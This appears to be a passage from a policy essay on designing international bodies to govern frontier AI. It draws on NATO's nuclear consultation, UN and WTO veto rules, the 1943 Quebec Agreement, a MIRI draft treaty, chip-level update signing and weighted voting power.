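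That same month West Germany insisted that hosts should have special influence over decisions to use the weapons. A year later the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected. These were the countries on or from whose territory NATO would use the weapons, those that supplied the warheads, and those that supplied or manned the aircraft and missiles. This fell short of a veto, but it went further than the answer Norway received in 1960, when it asked NATO not to use nuclear weapons against targets on Norwegian territory without Norway's approval. The commander at the time, General Lauris Norstad, promised only that commanders would seek approval "to the maximum practicable extent".

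In the 1968 questionnaire, NATO's staff asked, among other things, who would make the final decision on using nuclear weapons and whether consultation should aim at a common judgement. The allies other than the United States agreed that governments should be able to express their views in NATO's council or its defence committee, and that the Secretary General should pass the results to the nuclear powers. They did not ask for unanimity, and they left the final decision to the nuclear power concerned. Canada and Britain suggested also letting the council block a strike after the US president had released the weapons. American officials refused, arguing that an enemy could then paralyse NATO by destroying a single channel of communication.

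The new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, said in 1969 that detailed procedures would constrain the decision-maker and weaken deterrence. In 1974 Donald Rumsfeld told a NATO meeting that consultation was not meant to produce a collective view. A 1985 report to the US Senate concluded that the United States had no obligation to consult, because the Athens promise applied only when time and circumstances permitted.

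According to Michaels, the Nuclear Planning Group made policy in peacetime but would have had no substantial part in a wartime decision. He argues that NATO deliberately left its wartime procedure vague because exact rules would have exposed disagreements among the members. The vagueness preserved unity during the Cold War but might have caused chaos in an actual war.

The Group still exists more than three decades after the Soviet Union dissolved. An American chairs its senior advisory body, the High Level Group, which advises on policy and planning. According to NATO (2026), the High Level Group practised the consultation procedure in February 2026. Outsiders learn less than they once did. The ministers published a communiqué after each of their meetings from 1967 until June 2007, according to Alberque's *NATO's Nuclear Communiqués*. UK Defence Journal's *NATO issues first nuclear statement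 in message to Moscow* describes a more recent statement by the ministers about modernising their capabilities and strengthening their planning.

### Who could stop an American strike from Europe

On paper, the allies now have much more than a right to be consulted. According to a 2022 NATO factsheet, any nuclear mission requires "explicit political approval" from the Nuclear Planning Group, as well as authorisation from the US president and the British prime minister. Because the Group decides by consensus, the wording implies that any member could block a mission.

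Jacklyn Majnemer, in *A Nuclear Veto?* (2025), asks whether NATO allies could prevent a nuclear strike in practice. The United States keeps an estimated 100 nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. It retains custody of them, and electronic locks prevent their use without its permission. Some allies that do not host bombs would support a NATO nuclear mission by refuelling aircraft or suppressing air defences. They could withhold that support if NATO's Nuclear Planning Group had not approved the mission, but the United States could do the work itself. Majnemer concludes that these allies have few practical means of preventing a strike.

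Countries that host American nuclear bombs have more say over their use. At Ghedi air base in Italy, Italian crews would deliver the bombs, so the Italian government could order them not to fly. But at Aviano, also in Italy, American crews would fly the mission. The United States could also move bombs out of a country that objected, unless the host closed its airspace or physically blocked the aircraft. Majnemer doubts that every host would be willing or able to do that to its main protector.

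Some hosts obtained written rights to consent. Italy secured a 1962 agreement that the two governments would decide together before anyone used the American nuclear weapons based in Italy. American negotiators first offered a vague reference to NATO procedures, but gave way when the Italians held out. Yet only the Jupiter missiles, which left Italy in 1963, had a physical system that required one key from each country. For the other weapons, Italy had to trust the United States to keep its word.

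Canada's agreement of 1963 required both governments to authorise use of the weapons, with prior consultation "where practical". Pearson had assured Canadians that their country would have a finger "on the safety catch", and he pressed for the provision as prime minister. The Canadian military objected because the weapons were for shooting down Soviet bombers, which might be overhead before the two governments had talked. In 1965 the governments agreed on emergencies in which the commander of the joint air defence could act without Canadian authorisation, including a Soviet attack on North America or on another NATO member. The weapons were most likely to be used in emergencies such as these, so the 1965 agreement removed much of Canada's veto.

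Britain later considered asking for a physical veto, in the form of a second key, when American cruise missiles were due to arrive in the early 1980s. Ministers decided against it because it would suggest they had lost confidence in the United States, and Italy would probably ask for one too. They relied instead on an existing understanding that the president and prime minister would decide jointly.

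Majnemer describes a trade-off between credibility and consensus. If every ally has a real veto, an enemy may reasonably doubt that NATO will ever use the weapons, so the weapons deter less. If the United States can use them alone, they deter more, but allies may suffer retaliation for a strike they opposed. Even small doubts add up quickly under a consensus rule. If each of the other thirty members of the Group had an independent 98 per cent chance of approving a particular mission, the chance that all thirty would approve would be 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or about 55 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it would fall to 21 per cent. The real figures would differ because allies influence one another.

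NATO eases the trade-off by officially promising consensus while leaving the United States able to act alone. Majnemer points out that this arrangement reassures allies only while they trust Washington, and argues that President Trump's hostility to several of them has weakened that trust.

### South Korea's Nuclear Consultative Group

In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, the United States and South Korea set up a smaller body, the Nuclear Consultative Group, to discuss nuclear planning. President Joe Biden promised to make every effort to consult South Korea about any possible use of nuclear weapons on the Korean Peninsula, and President Yoon Suk Yeol reaffirmed that South Korea would not build its own. The Group first met that July, and a year later the two governments approved guidelines for nuclear deterrence and operations on the peninsula.

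The Group has only two members, so it can meet and reach conclusions faster than NATO's, but South Korea has no other junior members to support it in an argument. The United States withdrew its last nuclear bombs from South Korea in 1991, so the South Korean government cannot withhold its own aircraft from a nuclear mission, as Italy could at Ghedi. The United States also does not promise consensus, so the Group's official rule is closer than NATO's to what would probably happen.

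South Korea has an unusually powerful outside option because it has the industry to build its own bomb. Majnemer cites Lauren Sukin's finding that stronger belief in America's nuclear commitment can increase public support for a South Korean arsenal. Sukin attributes this to fear that the United States might use its nuclear weapons when South Koreans did not want it to. If she is right, a firmer guarantee may not be enough to keep an ally from seeking its own weapons, and a say in planning may help. The 2023 declaration promised both, though it is too early to tell whether consultation has changed South Korean opinion.

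### The argument for consultative councils

The case for a body of this kind rests on four premises:

1. Junior members value being heard even when they cannot decide.
2. Consulting them costs the leading power little.
3. Consultation changes the plans that the leading power makes.
4. The leading power will still consult when time is short.

If junior members value a hearing and the leader gives up little by providing one, both have a reason to stay. Consultation changes the leader's conduct only if it affects the leader's plans and continues during emergencies.

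NATO's history supports the claim that junior members value a hearing. West Germany asked successive American presidents for assurances, and the Planning Group opened to all members in 1979 because nuclear deterrence had become more important to each of them. Governments value a hearing partly because of what it lets them tell their voters. NATO's Secretary General, Manlio Brosio, told Laird in 1969 that there had to be a plausible procedure "to show that all will have a chance to be heard". NATO's members also received American protection, however, so their staying does not prove that consultation alone would have kept them.

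The burden on the leader depends on how definite the promise is. A few meetings a year demanded almost nothing of the United States, which gained bases and political support in return. But American officials left the questionnaire unanswered, evidently because they thought a fixed procedure would be burdensome. Consultation can also give secrets away. In 1983 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told its officers abroad to look for preparations for a NATO nuclear attack, and described how nuclear consultations would begin. The premise is therefore true of the vague promises the United States made, but less true of the precise ones its allies wanted.

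There is moderate evidence that consultation changes plans. West Germany obtained "special weight" for hosts within a year of raising the matter. In 1969 NATO adopted its first political guidelines for the early use of nuclear weapons in a war, based on a draft by British and West German officials. In 2017 Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's Secretary General, credited the Planning Group with an indispensable role in reducing the nuclear systems in Europe from eleven types in 1971 to one. That claim is hard to assess, because the Cold War ended during that period and the United States had its own reasons to withdraw weapons. The 1969 guidelines are better evidence because allies wrote much of the text, although nobody can say whether an American president would have followed them.

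The evidence is weakest on whether the promise would hold under pressure. No NATO member has used a nuclear weapon since the alliance began, so the promise has never been fully tested. The nearest case came in October 1962, five months after Athens, when the United States confronted the Soviet Union over missiles in Cuba. NATO acknowledges that the United States did not consult its allies. Strictly, this did not break the promise, because the United States had agreed that year to consult on any use of nuclear weapons if time permitted, and it used none. But the confrontation lasted nearly two weeks and could have led to war in Europe.

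Exercises were not very reassuring. In 1975 American officials worried about how long requests took to travel from commanders to NATO headquarters and national capitals. After another exercise in 1977, they complained that players tended to skip the difficult decisions involved in taking fifteen countries to war. The 1983 command exercise Able Archer left out the political authorities altogether.

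The United States sometimes failed to consult its allies even when it had plenty of time. In 1973 it signed an agreement with the Soviet Union to consult urgently if the two faced a risk of nuclear war. It discussed the text with Britain but not with all its other allies, some of whom thought the agreement put talks with Moscow ahead of talks with them. A leading state may avoid consulting because it expects objections, not only because it is short of time.

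There is a stronger case that consultation keeps members together than that it restrains the leader in a crisis. A consultative council can still be useful if most of the important choices are made early, while plans are open to change.

### A council on frontier AI

Suppose the ten-state body in the earlier example is a consultative council of the United States and nine allies, and the company that plans to release its model on 1 March is American. The members might agree on the following timetable.

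| Occasion | What the United States discloses | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company prepares an unusually large training run | Expected abilities, planned tests, and the results that would delay a release | All member governments | Before training starts |
| The company tests the finished model | Results, known failures and safeguards | All member governments, with details useful to attackers going only to named safety institutes | By 1 January |
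| Members have sent objections | A written answer to each, with reasons | All member governments | By 15 February |
| An AI agent breaks into a member's systems | What happened and how to stop it | The affected state at once, the others within a day | As soon as the company or the US government knows |

The disclosure before training probably matters most. Once a company has spent heavily on a model and announced a release date, an objection is unlikely to stop it. Before training, a junior member might persuade the company to test the model in another language, or against the software that runs the member's hospitals. Members could also agree in advance that certain results would justify a delay, which would make it embarrassing for the United States to ignore those results later. The council might give special weight to states that host the data centres or whose public services would depend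 on the model.

The rules need a separate part for emergencies. If an AI agent is loose in a hospital network, the company should switch it off without waiting for ten governments to discuss it, and the United States should warn the affected country at once. This is only notification, but the delay of full consultation would do harm here.

Consultation is harder if the United States learns of an imminent cyberattack and wants to give an unreleased model to power grid defenders within twelve hours. The members could agree in advance that each member will keep an official on call, that the United States will allow two hours for replies, and that it may then give the model to a short list of defenders. A general release would still require the ordinary procedure.

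A government could abuse such an exception by calling every release urgent, much as "time and circumstances permitting" could excuse almost any failure to consult. The council could make this harder by defining an emergency in hours and requiring a written account within a week. If the United States used the exception five times in a year, the other members would know and could compare its reasons, but they could not overrule it.

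### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The US president controls American nuclear weapons, but private companies build and release American AI models. To keep a promise to disclose test results by 1 January, the US government would need a law, a contract or the companies' cooperation, and companies may resist giving commercial secrets to ten governments. A council could invite the companies to attend, but they could then negotiate directly with the junior members and make promises alongside the US government.

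Nuclear use would be a rare and dramatic event, whereas people use AI models every day and companies change them often. A council cannot discuss every update, so its members would have to agree on which changes are large enough to bring before it. But the council would handle releases and incidents every year, so its junior members would soon learn whether the United States answered their objections. That is an advantage over NATO, whose promise to consult on nuclear use has never been tested.

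A slow decision can make a nuclear deterrent useless, which is why Majnemer's trade-off is so severe. A developer that held back an ordinary AI model for two months to hear objections would mainly lose money and perhaps its lead over competitors. Credibility and consensus therefore conflict less for most AI releases than for nuclear deterrence. The conflict returns if the leading power believes it is in a close race with a rival, because it would then see consultation as lost time.

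NATO's members also shared an enemy, the Soviet Union, and could discuss their plans without Soviet officials present. A council on AI that included China would have no such privacy. The United States would hardly give Chinese officials an early account of a model's ability to break into computers, and China would be just as careful with information about its own models. The two governments agreed on a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but they remain rivals. If both sat on the council, they might exchange warnings about accidents and some testing methods. Junior members would probably learn about unreleased models outside the council, from whichever leading power trusted them more.

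## Consent, consensus and the veto

Weak states often want a veto as well as a hearing, and strong states usually try to keep the veto for themselves. A veto's value depends on the default rule, as in the example of the ninety-day delay, and on whether the state holding it can bear the consequences of using it.

### Who can block, and who gains from deadlock

Under a unanimity rule, every member has a veto. Forethought reports that early international organisations mostly worked this way because governments thought that binding a state against its will violated its sovereignty. Unanimity makes a body safe to join, but it also lets one reluctant government block all the others.

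If only a few members hold a veto, it protects only them. The others can lose any vote, and often their best hope is that the veto holders will disagree with one another.

A body that works by consensus adopts a proposal when no member present formally objects. Each member therefore has the legal power to block a proposal, but to use it a government has to object openly, often alone, to something that more powerful states want, and it may later lose aid or trade as a result. Large states risk less by objecting, while a small state will let through many proposals that it would never have voted for.

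Deadlock favours states that are content with the rule that applies when there is no agreement. Suppose the United States, China and Kenya each hold a veto over a ceiling on training runs. The United States wants the ceiling at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, China at 10<sup>25</sup> and Kenya at 10<sup>24</sup>. If a treaty has already fixed the ceiling at 10<sup>24</sup>, Kenya can keep it there, although the other two would like to raise it. But if there is no ceiling until all three agree, Kenya's veto is nearly useless, because Kenya can only threaten to leave training unlimited, which is the outcome it likes least. The United States can therefore hold out for 10<sup>26</sup>.

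Without Kenya's veto, the other two would raise a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> to at least 10<sup>25</sup>. They could not move a ceiling that already lay between their preferred figures, because any change would make one of them worse off.

### The Security Council

The main victors of the Second World War gave themselves a veto in the United Nations Security Council. They agreed on the voting formula at Yalta in February 1945, and the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, China and the Soviet Union, later succeeded by Russia) have held the veto ever since. Except on procedure, a decision now needs nine of fifteen votes, with no permanent member voting against. According to Forethought, the permanent members insisted on the veto and everybody else insisted on the supermajority. Seven of the ten elected members voting together can therefore also block a decision.

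Many smaller states objected to the veto when fifty governments met in San Francisco in the spring of 1945 to finish the UN Charter. Their leading spokesman was H. V. Evatt, Australia's foreign minister. He accepted that a great power might veto military action, but did not see why it should be able to stop the Security Council from helping to settle a dispute peacefully. The great powers conceded little beyond agreeing that nobody could veto discussion. Australia's amendment lost by twenty votes to ten, with fifteen abstentions. Tom Connally, an American senator, told the delegates that if they went home and said they had defeated the veto, they would also have to say they had torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his copy.

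The smaller states signed because an organisation without the United States or the Soviet Union could not have protected them. They remembered how weak the League of Nations had been without the United States. The Charter also offered the prospect of a conference to review its terms after ten years. That conference has never met, and any amendment needs ratification by all five permanent members, so any one of them can block a change to the veto.

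No permanent member has left the United Nations, whereas Japan, Germany and Italy all left the League in the 1930s. The veto has also kept the Council from ordering its members into a war against a nuclear power, though nuclear weapons gave them a good reason for caution anyway. But the Council has been of little use whenever a permanent member or its close ally was the problem. In February 2022, for example, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. The Soviet Union and Russia have together cast well over a hundred vetoes, and the United States has cast more than eighty.

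The effect of a veto often depends on what happens by default if no decision is adopted. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea. The panel closed a few weeks later because its mandate had an end date. The sanctions had no end date, so they remained in force, and any Russian proposal to lift them would have faced an American veto. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was deliberately designed around such a default. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Russia and China could not use a veto to protect Iran, because blocking that vote would bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025 and the sanctions returned, although Russia and China disputed that this was lawful.

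The early talks on controlling atomic energy had the opposite default, because without a treaty every state was free to build atomic weapons. The United States proposed an international authority in 1946 and wanted no veto over the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union answered in June 1947 with a control commission that had limited powers of inspection and was subject to the Security Council's veto. An official American chronology, published by the human rights group ICAAD, records that a UN commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to one that September, and in May 1948 voted nine to two to adjourn indefinitely. President Truman announced the first Soviet atomic explosion in September 1949.

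### Consensus in world trade

Powerful states can control a body whose members are formally equal. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty from 1948 until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995, gave each member one vote, but members soon stopped voting and worked by consensus. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg 2003) examines how the members with the largest markets still got most of what they wanted.

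Steinberg distinguishes bargaining based on law from bargaining based on power. In law-based bargaining, states rely on their formal right to object, so an agreement has to leave every state at least as well off as before, and the gains are roughly symmetrical. In power-based bargaining, states also use advantages from outside the rules, such as access to a large market. This gives stronger states influence that the formal rules don't show, and some states may end up worse off even though none objected. Steinberg finds that rounds of trade talks began with law-based bargaining and closed with power-based bargaining, so power shaped the stage that produced binding law. The United States and the European Community also dominated the agenda.

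In the round that created the WTO, many developing countries resisted new rules on patents and services. To end the round, the United States and the European Community put everything into a single package, joined the WTO and withdrew from the old GATT. A country that refused the package would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. Like Mexico in Gruber's account, it could say no but could not keep things as they were. Pauwelyn (2005), in *The Transformation of World Trade*, counts more than thirty WTO agreements, all but two of which bound all 148 members at the time.

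Steinberg calls the consensus rule "organized hypocrisy" and explains that powerful states keep it because it helps them draft proposals that will pass. When every member may object, the discussion reveals what each would accept. A consensus body for AI would probably help the United States and China in the same way.

His evidence comes mainly from the period when two markets dominated world trade, and consensus has been harder to reach since. The round that began at Doha in 2001 never produced the comprehensive agreement that members had planned. For about four months in 2014, India held up a finished agreement on customs procedures until it got better protection for its public food stocks. A much smaller country could hardly have done so. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) argues more generally that consensus favours the status quo and that some members can maintain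 a veto more easily than others.

The United States has used consensus more destructively. Defendants in WTO disputes had lost their veto over rulings, but members still appointed the appeal judges by consensus. From 2017 the United States refused to agree to any appointments. Judges' terms ran out, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear an appeal. A government that lost a case could then stall the ruling by filing an appeal, since there was no working court to hear it.

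### Britain's written veto over the bomb

In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed at Quebec to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Under the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), as reproduced by Atomic Archive, each government promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain was the junior partner, since nearly all the large plants were American. Yet on paper it could block any American use of the bomb by withholding consent. In return, Britain let the US president decide what commercial use it could make of atomic energy after the war.

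The two leaders also set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. It was to agree on the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle questions of interpretation. The agreement contained no voting rule, and the governments kept control of the Committee. With Canada's support Britain could match the Americans three to three, but when the British tried to save the postwar relationship in April 1946, the Canadian member supported the American position.

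Britain exercised its right of consent once. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first atomic test, Field Marshal Wilson told the Committee that the British government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. Because Churchill's government agreed with the United States, the case does not show whether a British refusal would have stopped Truman.

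The agreement had no end date. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill promised that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it (Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944)). But the agreement and the promise were both secret, and Roosevelt had submitted neither to Congress. In August 1946 the Atomic Energy Act severely restricted the sharing of atomic information with any foreign country, including Britain. Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, identifies the Act as the main obstacle to exchange in later years.

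Secrecy also hurt Britain when it asked for new terms. The Americans objected that they would have to register any revised agreement with the United Nations, which might upset the talks there on international control. Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, complained that the Americans cooperated willingly on raw materials, where they gained, but much less so where Britain would gain.

Congressional leaders were dismayed when they learned of the consent clause. Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper urged the administration to get rid of it, according to papers filed with Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large* (1950). The administration also wanted more uranium because the American bomb programme was running short. The two countries had been dividing new ore equally since July 1946, and Britain had accumulated some 3,200 tons, far more than it could use.

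Lovett (1948) described the negotiations to Congress in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*. The British arrived with orders not to ship "a single pound" of their stockpile. The Americans replied that no part of the Western world could feel secure if American bomb production suffered. In January 1948 the British gave up the consent clause and most of their idle uranium, and the United States got all the ore from the Belgian Congo for two years. Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas. Lovett described even that as "heavily loaded in our favor", though he was speaking to politicians he wanted to please. Britain badly needed American money at the time. In 1954 an MP asked Churchill about a claim in Vandenberg's published papers involving a condition for Marshall Aid (Hansard (1954)).

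Attlee tried again in December 1950, after Truman had alarmed Europe by mentioning the bomb at a press conference about Korea. Truman told him privately that he would not consider using it without consulting Britain. He refused to put this in writing, saying that if a man's word was no good "it wasn't made any better by writing it down". Truman's officials had advised him to make no commitment. They drafted a communiqué in which he said only that he wished to keep the prime minister informed, and then argued that the British should delete the promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own files. In seven years, Britain had gone from having a right of consent to having an unwritten promise of consultation, and then to notification.

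Britain might have kept the veto if the Senate had approved it, because Congress could then have ended it only by openly breaking the promise. But senators who found the clause intolerable in 1947 would probably have rejected it in 1943. Britain could therefore probably have obtained the veto only in secret, and that secrecy made it easier for the United States to abandon.

The uranium was a better asset, because Britain could have made each shipment conditional on the Americans keeping the consent clause. Instead, Britain traded away the ore and the clause together because it needed American money and protection more than the Americans needed Britain. It also had no physical control over the weapons. It did better with the airfields it controlled, which American bombers needed. By 1952 Truman had accepted that using those bases in an emergency would be a matter for joint decision. Control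 of bases later gave NATO's host states their influence too.

Having its own bomb helped Britain only in part. After Britain had tested atomic and hydrogen weapons, the United States changed its law in 1958 and resumed close collaboration. Britain regained access to information but never regained a general veto. It is hard to imagine any asset that would have made the United States accept a foreign veto over its main weapon for long after the war.

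### A treaty with two vetoes

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would give vetoes to the two states that could most easily wreck it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers believe that AI much more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. The treaty would stop the development of such AI until it was safe, which they think could take decades. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

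An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty and need consensus for every proactive decision. A technical body under a Director-General would track chips, monitor training and adjust the technical rules, but either Council member could veto its actions.

| Matter | Who decides | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | The treaty prohibits it, and the technical body may change the limit or grant exceptions | The prohibition stands |
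| Training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing | The run does not start |
| An urgent tightening of the limits | The Director-General, at once | The change lapses after thirty days |
| A challenge inspection of a suspected site | The Council, by consensus | No inspection |
| An amendment to the treaty | The Council, by consensus | The text stays as it is |

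Deadlock would mostly prevent AI development, whereas the deadlock of 1948 left every state free to build. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, and the treaty's limit is strict enough that no one could use that much computation to train a model again without an exception. Neither leading power could relax the limit unless the other agreed, and junior members would benefit from the two powers' suspicion of each other.

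The same rule would protect a leading power suspected of cheating. If Japan asked for an inspection of a Chinese data centre, China could refuse in the Council, and the draft doesn't require members to stand aside in their own case. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. For the two leaders, the draft offsets the risk of a refused inspection by giving each of them all the technical body's information and protecting their own intelligence gathering. Most junior members have no comparable way to check for cheating.

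Urgent changes would also fail if the leaders deadlocked. Suppose a new method makes a run of 10<sup>23</sup> operations dangerous, and the Director-General lowers the limit. If either leader objects, the old limit returns after thirty days. Even an unchanged limit loosens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after two years a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could match one that needs 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> today. The draft restricts the research behind such progress, but the group expects that some may continue. A safer default would keep an emergency tightening in force until both leaders agreed to lift it, but they might then be reluctant to give the Director-General any emergency power.

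The other parties would have duties much like those of the two leaders, but very few rights. They could request inspections, raise complaints, recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The Council, made up of China and the United States, could invite some of them to its debates and show them sensitive information. It could also amend the treaty without the other parties' consent. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need signatures from a Chinese and an American inspector, and could appeal only to the Council.

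A party could withdraw after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable every cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025). If it seemed to be developing superintelligence after leaving, others could respond with anything from sanctions to military strikes. The Council would review such strikes, but each leader could apparently block a finding against itself.

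Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that no agreement on AI can work without these two countries, and that each further veto would make the rules slower and harder to change. They leave room for other states with particular leverage to negotiate their way in.

### Who may change the rules inside a chip

Governments could build a veto into chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines chips with a secure processor that could block computations that break agreed rules. Members would have to update those rules as AI changed, and a chip would accept an update only with the right digital signatures. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring consensus among named approvers or, alternatively, a supermajority.

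A supermajority of this kind is often called k-of-n voting, in which an update takes effect once any k of the n members have signed it. Any n − k + 1 members can block an update by refusing to sign. The possibilities for a hypothetical body of ten states that includes the United States and China are shown below.

| Required signatures | States that can impose an update | States that can block it |
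|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Those two | Either of them |
| Any seven of ten | Any seven | Any four |
| The United States, China and any five others | The two and five others | Either of the two, or any four others |
| All ten | All ten together | Any one |

If updates need approval only from the two leading powers, those two could collude to let their own chips train larger models while keeping everyone else's chips under the old limit, and the other eight members could not stop them. Under seven-of-ten voting, the number of signatures matters less than their independence. If six members always sign with the United States, it controls the updates by itself, and China would then refuse to put such chips in its data centres. Requiring signatures from both leading powers and five other members guards against both dangers but makes deadlock more frequent.

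Aarne and Petrie describe a hardware design for two blocs that do not trust each other. Everything passes through two processors, one made by each bloc, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device if they trusted the blocs not to collude.

A chip also needs a default for when an update expires and members cannot agree on the next one. If chips stopped working, any state with a veto could shut down everybody's computers, including those that run hospitals. If they kept the old rules, one member could preserve a dangerous loophole. Aarne and Petrie consider falling back on a baseline set of rules, which would also serve as a bill of rights. These rules might let people keep using existing models but block large training runs. If the chips required a junior member's signature, that member would hold a stronger veto than Britain did in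 1943, because the leader could bypass it only by replacing or breaking into the hardware.

### Should only two states hold a veto?

The United States and China can each destroy an agreement by leaving it, whatever the voting rule. A formal veto gives them a less drastic way to protect themselves, and neither is likely to accept strict limits on training without one. Maggi and Morelli suggest, for much the same reason, that sometimes only powerful members should hold a veto. A veto for every junior member would let any one of them hold up an urgent change, perhaps at the request of the United States or China. If the default forbids dangerous training, junior members also get much of what they want without a vote, because the two rivals have to agree before either can go further.

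That protection lasts only as long as the rivals stay suspicious of each other. They must cooperate well enough to run the treaty, and in doing so they may find a shared interest in exempting their own laboratories and keeping everyone else behind. Junior members could not block such a bargain, and under the MIRI draft they could not safely leave either. Governments that foresee this may refuse to join. The leaders could force some of them to join by withholding chips, but would then depend on reluctant members to report hidden data centres.

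The danger is greatest when the two leaders, the United States and China, relax a limit or exempt themselves from it, so junior members have most reason to demand a say in those decisions. They need much less say over emergency restrictions, where delay could be dangerous. Inspections should go ahead unless a large majority objects, so that neither leader can use its veto to shield its own data centres. The United States and China might refuse this rule because they want to keep that protection, and junior members would then learn a good deal about how far either meant to be bound.

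## Weighted votes and double majorities

Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, often in proportion to how much they invest in a common project or how much they use it. A leading power that would reject one state, one vote for decisions about its AI companies might accept a rule that gives it half the votes. The other members' influence then depends largely on the threshold, the share of votes a proposal needs to pass.

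### Votes and power

Suppose the four members of a body hold 52, 20, 18 and 10 votes. If a proposal needs 51 votes, the largest member can pass it alone, and the other three, with 48 votes between them, can neither pass nor block a proposal. If a proposal needs 67, the largest member needs the support of the second or the third. The smallest still has no power, because its 10 votes bring the largest only to 62, and any group that reaches 67 with its help has enough votes without it.

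The Banzhaf index measures this. A group of members is winning if it has enough votes to pass a proposal, and a member is critical to a winning group if the group would lose without that member's votes. A member's index is the number of winning groups to which it is critical, divided by the total of these numbers for all members. At a threshold of 67, there are six winning groups.

| Winning group | Votes | Critical members |
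|---|---|---|
| 52 and 20 | 72 | 52 and 20 |
| 52 and 18 | 70 | 52 and 18 |
| 52, 20 and 18 | 90 | 52 |
| 52, 20 and 10 | 82 | 52 and 20 |
| 52, 18 and 10 | 80 | 52 and 18 |
| All four | 100 | 52 |

The last column has ten entries. The largest member appears six times, the next two twice each, and the smallest never, so their shares of power are 60, 20, 20 and 0 per cent. Other thresholds give very different results with the same votes.

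| Threshold | Power of 52 | Power of 20 | Power of 18 | Power of 10 | Winning groups, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| 62 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 7 |
| 67 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 6 |
| 75 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4 |
| 91 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |

Each higher threshold in this table reduces the largest member's power, but the other members don't always gain. The smallest member has as much power as the second and third largest at a threshold of 62, none at 67, and as much as they do again at 75. Higher thresholds also make it harder to pass anything, and at 91 every member must vote in favor.

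From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg, the smallest member of the European Community, had a vote in its Council but no influence on the outcome (Petróczy 2026, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*). Luxembourg had one of the seventeen votes, the other five governments had four or two each, and a proposal from the European Commission needed twelve to pass. The others' votes always added up to an even number, so they could never reach exactly eleven, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered.

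A double majority requires a share of both the votes and the members. The Community used one for decisions that did not start with a Commission proposal. These needed twelve votes from at least four governments, so if only France, West Germany and Italy were in favour, Luxembourg could be the fourth. In the four-member example, under a rule requiring 51 votes and three members, the largest member would need any two partners. It would have 40 per cent of the power and the others 20 per cent each, as at a threshold of 75 votes. In the count of members, the one with 10 votes counts the same as one with 20, and would still do so if their votes changed.

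The index treats every group as equally likely, as if each government tossed a coin, but real governments have allies. If the member with 20 votes relies on the largest member for its defence and always votes with it, a threshold of 67 does not restrain the largest member. Requiring a minimum number of members to agree has a similar weakness, since a leading state can reach that number with the votes of small states that depend on it.

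### Intelsat

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, gave its leading member, the United States, a clear majority of the votes but required it to find partners for important decisions. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how it began. In the early 1960s the United States was losing the space race but led in communications satellites. It could have built a system alone, but it wanted a success that would impress developing countries. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private network serving only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other nations. American officials kept the talks out of the United Nations, where they expected demands for one vote per country. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system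 but realised they lacked the technology.

The governments signed an interim agreement in August 1964. Each member's votes matched its share of the costs, which was based on estimates of international telephone traffic. Long-distance domestic calls counted too, so the United States got extra votes for calls to places such as Hawaii. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the American share as 61.0 per cent. Forethought gives 60.1, but the nineteen listed shares add up to 100 only if the American share is 61.0. Members that joined later could take no more than 17 per cent between them, so the American share could never fall below about half.

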